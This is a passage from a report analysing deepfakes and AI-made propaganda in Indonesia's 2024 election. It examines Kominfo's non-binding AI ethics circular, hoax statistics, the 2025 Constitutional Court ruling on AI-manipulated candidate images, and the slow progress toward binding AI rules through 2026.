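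Kominfo's own count of election hoaxes rose faster as the vote approached. The ministry found 160 between 17 July 2023 and 6 January 2024, according to the book *Jurnalisme Cek Fakta Melawan Disinformasi Pemilu 2024* (Alamsyah, Wijaya and colleagues, 2024). By 31 January the total was 238, so the rate had risen from about one new hoax a day to about three. Those 238 hoaxes had appeared in 3,087 posts. On 19 March Budi gave a total of 3,235 "hoaxes", which almost certainly means posts. He said the ministry had removed 1,971 of them and labelled the rest as hoaxes, according to ANTARA's *Menkominfo turunkan 1.971 berita hoaks di medsos tentang Pemilu* (2024).

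Other monitors counted different things. CekFakta, a coalition of newsrooms and fact-checkers, published 2,268 debunking articles between January and 20 April 2024, including 851 about the presidential race. It recorded 56 hoaxes on voting day, according to Tempo's *CekFakta.com Coalition Records 56 Hoaxes During Election Day* (2024). The election supervisor, Bawaslu, flagged only 355 online items during the campaign. It classed 340 of them as hate speech and 5 as fake news, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Information Disruption in the 2024 Election and Anticipation of Simultaneous Regional Elections* (2024). Adding these counts together makes little sense because the monitors' definitions differ so much.

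None of these counts separates AI-made hoaxes from the rest. According to Rumah Pemilu, Septiaji said after the election that disinformation often used genuine photos that were cropped or presented misleadingly, and that AI content was only starting to appear in Indonesia.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms in 2024, according to Government Technology's *How much election-related misinformation on Meta's apps was made by AI?*. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) describes this as a share of election misinformation alone, but that share is probably larger. Meta's figure also combines Indonesia's election with at least ten others and excludes YouTube and TikTok, where Mafindo found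 44% of the hoaxes it recorded in early 2024.

Fact-checkers may also have missed some AI fakes. Septiaji said audio was among the hardest material to check, and that tools for detecting AI in it reached only 70% confidence. Cheerful propaganda such as the gemoy cartoon gives fact-checkers nothing to debunk. Ross Tapsell, a professor at the Australian National University, told Indonesian fact-checkers in May 2024 that such positive campaigns made it harder to define disinformation, according to the foreword to the book by Alamsyah and colleagues.

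### What decided the vote

The election commission's official count, announced on 20 March 2024, gave Prabowo 58.6% of the vote, Anies 24.9% and Ganjar 16.5%. Prabowo was already well ahead before the official campaign began. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Campaigns* reports his support at 45.3% in the ISEAS–LSI survey, against 23.7% for Ganjar and 22.4% for Anies. The article came out about three weeks before campaigning ended, so these figures must be from the November interviews.

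By February, half of the previously undecided voters had chosen Prabowo, and fewer than a fifth had chosen each of his rivals, according to Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Election*. Fulcrum also reports that almost a third of Ganjar's early supporters had switched to Prabowo. Those who switched made up about seven percentage points of the electorate, roughly half of the difference between Prabowo's share in November and his official result. Neither of the two fakes explains the switch well, because the scolding attacked Anies, and people who favoured Ganjar were less likely than others to have seen the Arabic speech.

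President Joko Widodo's backing is a more plausible explanation. Widodo and Ganjar both came from the PDI-P party, but Widodo's son was on Prabowo's ticket, so voters who liked the president had a reason to leave Ganjar. This is an inference from who switched and does not measure the president's influence. The candidates' qualities probably counted too. ISEAS (2024) found that personality and policy seemed to matter to voters only when these set one candidate apart.

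Some writers think AI had more influence on voters. Rappler concluded that Prabowo's "AI-fueled reputation" had finally won him the presidency. Fulcrum's *How TikTok's Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia's 2024 Election* argues that his TikTok campaign, which included AI-generated visuals, connected with younger voters in ways no other medium matched.

The survey gives this argument some support. In ISEAS's *Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (2025), a longer study of the election, people aged 15 to 24 named TikTok as their most important source of election news. But TikTok ranked only tenth of fifteen sources for trust, even among the young. Prabowo was also very popular with young voters, which fits the idea that TikTok helped him, though many of them may have watched his videos because they already liked him.

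The same study looked at swing voters (people who began undecided or did not firmly support any candidate). Their votes shifted when their belief in prominent propaganda stories changed, but hearing more disinformation or propaganda was not enough to change their votes. Here too, the choice of candidate may have changed the belief, since a voter who has settled on Prabowo has a reason to stop believing the nepotism charge. The study has a chapter on deepfakes and voting, but its published summary gives no estimate of how many votes they changed and describes their impact as "nuanced and complex".

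The size of Prabowo's win puts some limit on that impact. He needed more than half the vote to avoid a run-off, and he finished 8.6 points above that. If only about 5% of voters saw the Arabic speech and believed it, the clip could not account for that margin even if all of them had voted for him because of it, and many must have supported him already.

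## Was the circular toothless, and did binding rules follow?

Eight days after Budi signed the circular, analysts were calling it toothless. *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say* (Hadi, 2023) reported their complaints that the circular bound nobody and that the government should have concentrated on more basic legislation, such as the cybersecurity bill, to prepare for binding AI rules. Other experts told the same newspaper that the circular was itself a crucial step towards such rules.

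The ministry had already conceded the first complaint at the press conference on 22 December, where Budi said the circular was "not legally binding, because it is ethical", according to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*. The ministry would deal with violations under existing laws, including the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law, Indonesia's main law on online conduct) and the Personal Data Protection Law (the PDP Law). He called the circular a "bridge" to a fuller law on AI, which would have to wait for the parliament to be elected in 2024.

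A month later, in VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations*, Nezar called the circular "soft regulation" that could become the basis for higher rules. He added the Copyright Law to the list of statutes that already applied, and said the ministry had begun work on a ministerial regulation on AI governance. Wahyudi Djafar, who headed the rights group ELSAM, also defended starting with ethics and moving on in stages.

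Haryanto (2024), in *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, thought the voluntary circular was a strategic move and pointed out that Singapore had recently issued non-binding guidance too. But he worried that nobody had settled who would regulate AI. The national research agency was leading work on a presidential regulation, the cyber agency was writing its own ethical standards, and the financial regulator had already issued a guideline for fintech companies.

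### Could other laws back the circular?

One reply to the critics relied on Article 40A, a new provision in the second amendment to the ITE Law. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners explains that the article makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. To meet that responsibility, the government can order electronic system operators to adjust their systems or take other specific actions, and the operators must comply. The firm reports that a senior ministry official suggested using this power if operators ignored the circular's ethical requirements.

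This could work for some problems. If a video platform refused to label AI-made political adverts, the ministry could order it to add labels, arguing that an accountable ecosystem needs them. The statute would make the order binding, and the circular would only help explain what the ministry meant by "accountable". The platform might still object that a minister cannot make voluntary guidance compulsory by repeating it in an order.

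Article 40A has limits as a remedy for election fakes. It applies to operators, so it does not reach a party official or volunteer who posts a fake, and changing a platform's system does not punish that person. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners understand that the drafters made the article very broad on purpose, to cover any situation. In early 2024 that meant giving wide powers over online platforms to a government whose president had a son on the ballot, which critics who wanted an enforceable circular might not have welcomed.

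Article 35 of the ITE Law, a criminal provision, also covers many deepfakes. It forbids manipulating or creating electronic information so that people will take it for authentic data, and the maximum penalty is 12 years in prison and a fine of 12 billion rupiah. It applies to anyone, including the politicians and volunteers whom the circular left out. The minister's reply therefore had some substance, at least for fakes meant to pass as real.

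### Three tests from the campaign

Golkar's AI video of Suharto is a hard case for both sides. The circular did not address Golkar as a political party or Erwin Aksa as the person who posted the video. It did address the social networks that carried the video, but it set few expectations for them as hosts. It was aimed more at the makers of the image and voice tools.

The value that applied most directly was credibility and accountability. Golkar openly defended the video, so the public knew who was answerable for it. The speech is harder to call trustworthy, because Suharto never gave it. People who found the video disrespectful to the dead or to Suharto's victims could also have appealed to the value of humanity, which has a clause on social relations and beliefs.

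No obvious sanction was available. BenarNews reports that the election commission, KPU, prohibited false information in its guidelines for online campaigning. But Erwin had disclosed in his caption that the video was AI-made, which would also be a good defence under Article 35. Jeirry Sumampow, coordinator of the Indonesian Voters Committee, told BenarNews that the rules needed to be clearer on whether campaigns could use figures who had died. In this case the critics were right that existing law left a gap.

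By contrast, it is difficult to find anything in the circular that the gemoy avatar violated. The circular was not addressed to Prabowo's campaign. It may have been addressed to Midjourney, but a cartoon with chubby cheeks contains no factual claim that could be untrustworthy. The main objection was that the cartoon distracted voters from the allegations about Prabowo's past, and none of the nine values covers what a campaign leaves out. Existing law offered no clear sanction either. The avatar most plainly broke Midjourney's own ban on political campaign images, which is a matter between the company and its customer.

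The fake clip of Surya Paloh scolding Anies was the most clearly deceptive of the three. It failed the test of credibility, and its makers did not take responsibility for it. If they were private individuals using a voice-cloning tool, the circular did not address them, and the platforms' duties were as limited as they were for the Suharto video. But Article 35 and KPU's prohibitions on defamation and false information fit this clip well. It would have been hard to find the makers and prove their intent within a few weeks, and a stricter circular would not have made that easier.

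The circular was toothless, but for the election its choice of addressees was at least as big a weakness as its lack of penalties. If Kominfo had issued the same text as a binding regulation, it still would not have covered Golkar, Prabowo's campaign or the anonymous makers of fakes. Toolmakers would have had to write ethics policies, which might have led some of them to block cloned voices of politicians, though the text did not require that.

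### What the regulators did

Eight months before the vote, KPU said that AI was beyond its remit and that it would accept AI campaigning that broke no existing law, as Suhenda (2023) reported in *KPU won't regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*. KPU still had no rules on AI when the Suharto video appeared in January 2024.

Nurul Amalia, a researcher at the Association for Elections and Democracy, told BenarNews that her group had suggested that KPU and Bawaslu jointly issue ground rules, including a disclaimer on any campaign content made with AI. A disclaimer rule would have suited the Suharto video, which was already captioned, and might have helped viewers of the free-milk advert, which showed lifelike children. It would have done little about the Paloh clip, since people who forge a recording are unlikely to label it.

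Wasisto Raharjo Djati, a political researcher at the national research agency, told BenarNews that the use of AI in the campaign was "still reasonable", though he thought Indonesia would need special rules later.

Kominfo treated deepfakes like other hoaxes, by removing or labelling posts. In a video from late 2023, for example, President Joko Widodo seemed to give a speech in fluent Mandarin. Hadi and Gandryani (2025), in *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu*, note that the video fitted an old rumour that he was a lackey of China, and that the ministry published a notice calling it disinformation. Such a notice can help people who are unsure about a video, but it imposes nothing on whoever made the video.

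Hadi and Gandryani, two law lecturers in Surabaya, argue that KPU and Bawaslu struggled to act because of a legal vacuum. Article 280 of the 2017 Election Law lists prohibited kinds of campaigning, but none mentions AI. Drawing on a focus group that included both bodies, the media research group Remotivi found that KPU, Bawaslu, the broadcasting commission and Kominfo often worked within legal limits that did not match, which made it harder to supervise digital campaigns.

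"Vacuum" is a little too strong, because KPU's guidelines already covered false information, including lies about candidates produced by software. But there was a vacuum around labelled fakes of dead people, flattering synthetic images and the question of who should act first.

Nobody appears to have invoked the circular in any of the three cases. BenarNews mentioned it in its report on the Suharto video only to say that it was advisory. This is unsurprising, since the ministry had told everyone to use other laws and the bodies in charge of the election had no role in the circular.

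### The Constitutional Court steps in

The one binding rule on AI in campaigns came from a voter's lawsuit. Gugum Ridho Putra, the lawyer who warned of unlimited AI propaganda after the Suharto video, had already petitioned the Constitutional Court. The court's *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023* gives the filing date as 27 November 2023, the same day Kominfo was collecting comments on its draft circular.

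The petition centred on Article 1 point 35 of the Election Law, which defines campaigning as persuading voters by offering a vision, a mission, a programme or the "self-image" (*citra diri*) of whoever is standing for election. Gugum objected that the law did not stop candidates from presenting pictures and voices heavily polished with AI as authentic. He argued that a voter like him might no longer recognise the real candidate. He wanted campaign material to be free of AI manipulation or, failing that, to carry a readable notice.

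The Court ruled on 2 January 2025, more than ten months after the vote. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), photos and images of election participants must now be "original and most recent", and participants must not "excessively" manipulate them with AI. The judges accepted that some candidates displayed pictures that no longer matched their appearance. They reasoned that such pictures could raise a candidate's "brand equity" with voters, including voter loyalty, and so damage voters' ability to choose well. They relied on the constitution's guarantees of honest elections and access to information, and applied the principle to presidential, legislative and regional elections.

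Gugum won only in part. The new definition covers photos and images but not voices. The judges also refused to add the requirement on campaign material, including the notice, because that would have meant writing a new rule themselves. They suggested that lawmakers consider the requirement when revising the Election Law. The deputy chief justice, Saldi Isra, also rejected Gugum's separate request to stop officials from campaigning for their relatives, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's news report on the hearing, *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025).

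The ruling would have made little difference to two of the three campaign cases. Suharto was not standing for election, and the Paloh clip was an attack by someone else, in a cloned voice. The gemoy avatar is a harder case because the ruling's word "excessively" can be read two ways. The avatar was an AI-made picture of a candidate on his own billboards, and it surely raised his brand equity, so a strict reader could say that the ruling now forbids it. A more relaxed reader could answer that the judges were worried about pictures that pass for real photographs, and that no voter mistook the avatar, with its oversized eyes, for a photograph of Prabowo.

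The Court told KPU not to give "self-image" different meanings in different situations. It also said that any other provision of the Election Law affected by the new definition must follow it. That makes the ruling binding on election organisers, but it gives them no test for what counts as excessive and no specific penalty. In November 2025 Hadi and Gandryani wrote that Indonesia still had no specific rules on AI in elections, and they urged lawmakers to respond to the ruling. KPU will need more practical guidance before the next general election, due in 2029.

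### Did the first step lead anywhere?

Some binding rules on AI followed the circular, though none is about elections. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists two. One, Komdigi's Regulation No. 15 of 2025, has been in force since 22 October 2025 and sets standards for businesses that do AI-based programming. They must adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics, meet staff skill requirements, tell the public about their innovations, and report to the ministry every year on how they manage and secure data.

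A 2021 regulation already required the same businesses to have an internal ethics policy, which was the circular's main request, so the 2025 regulation mainly adds the supervision. It leaves out the wider group of online operators that the circular addressed, and it seems much narrower than the AI governance rules that Nezar described in January 2024.

The other is a trade ministry regulation, No. 19 of 2026, in force since 8 June 2026. Online sellers must tell consumers when they use AI to generate, display, recommend or promote goods and services, and must make sure that AI-generated information is accurate and accountable. The wording is close to the circular's sixth value, and the labelling duty resembles what Nezar had wanted transparency to mean. The circular may have influenced the regulation, although similar ideas were common around the world by then. An online shop that uses AI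 pictures to sell gemoy sweatshirts may now have to label them, but the regulation does not apply to a campaign that puts the same pictures on a billboard.

Broader rules have been slow to arrive. Komdigi drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and the other a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029. Unlike the circular, both would be binding. Nandini, of the ministry's legal bureau, writes that the ethics regulation is necessary because Indonesia has no systematic national guideline on AI ethics, even though the ministry had issued nine national values about two years earlier. Nandini also mentions plans to launch the roadmap in July 2025 and says the ministry has no plans to amend the ITE Law to deal with AI.

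By June 2026, both drafts had reached the State Secretariat, which handles the president's paperwork (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*). The drafts set out broad principles and aim to attract investment in talent and infrastructure, so even a signed presidential regulation may contain few specific duties. In September, the Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and decrees alone were "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology.

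Although the launch had seemed near, the government was still formulating the roadmap and the ethics guidelines in late October 2026, according to ANTARA News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). In the meantime it was relying on the ITE Law and the PDP Law, as Budi had said in December 2023. Nezar, still deputy minister, said that officials needed to map developments first so that regulation would not become "overly burdensome". This caution has some merit, because AI has changed a great deal since 2023 and a detailed law from that year would already look dated. But it is harder to reconcile with the idea that the circular was a short-term measure.

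Parliament has barely started work on an AI law. On 17 November 2026, Commission I of the House of Representatives proposed an AI bill for the 2027 national legislation programme, the list of bills parliament plans to take up. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that the commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, thought Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. Bob Hasan, who chairs the legislation body that compiles the list, said the bill could go on the short-term list if it had an academic paper, the background study that accompanies a bill, but would otherwise have to go on the medium-term list.

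Progress has also been slow on the cybersecurity law that critics wanted first. Nearly three years after analysts made that case, Commission I was still working on the bill, which was partly why it left Bob's body to judge how urgent the AI bill was.
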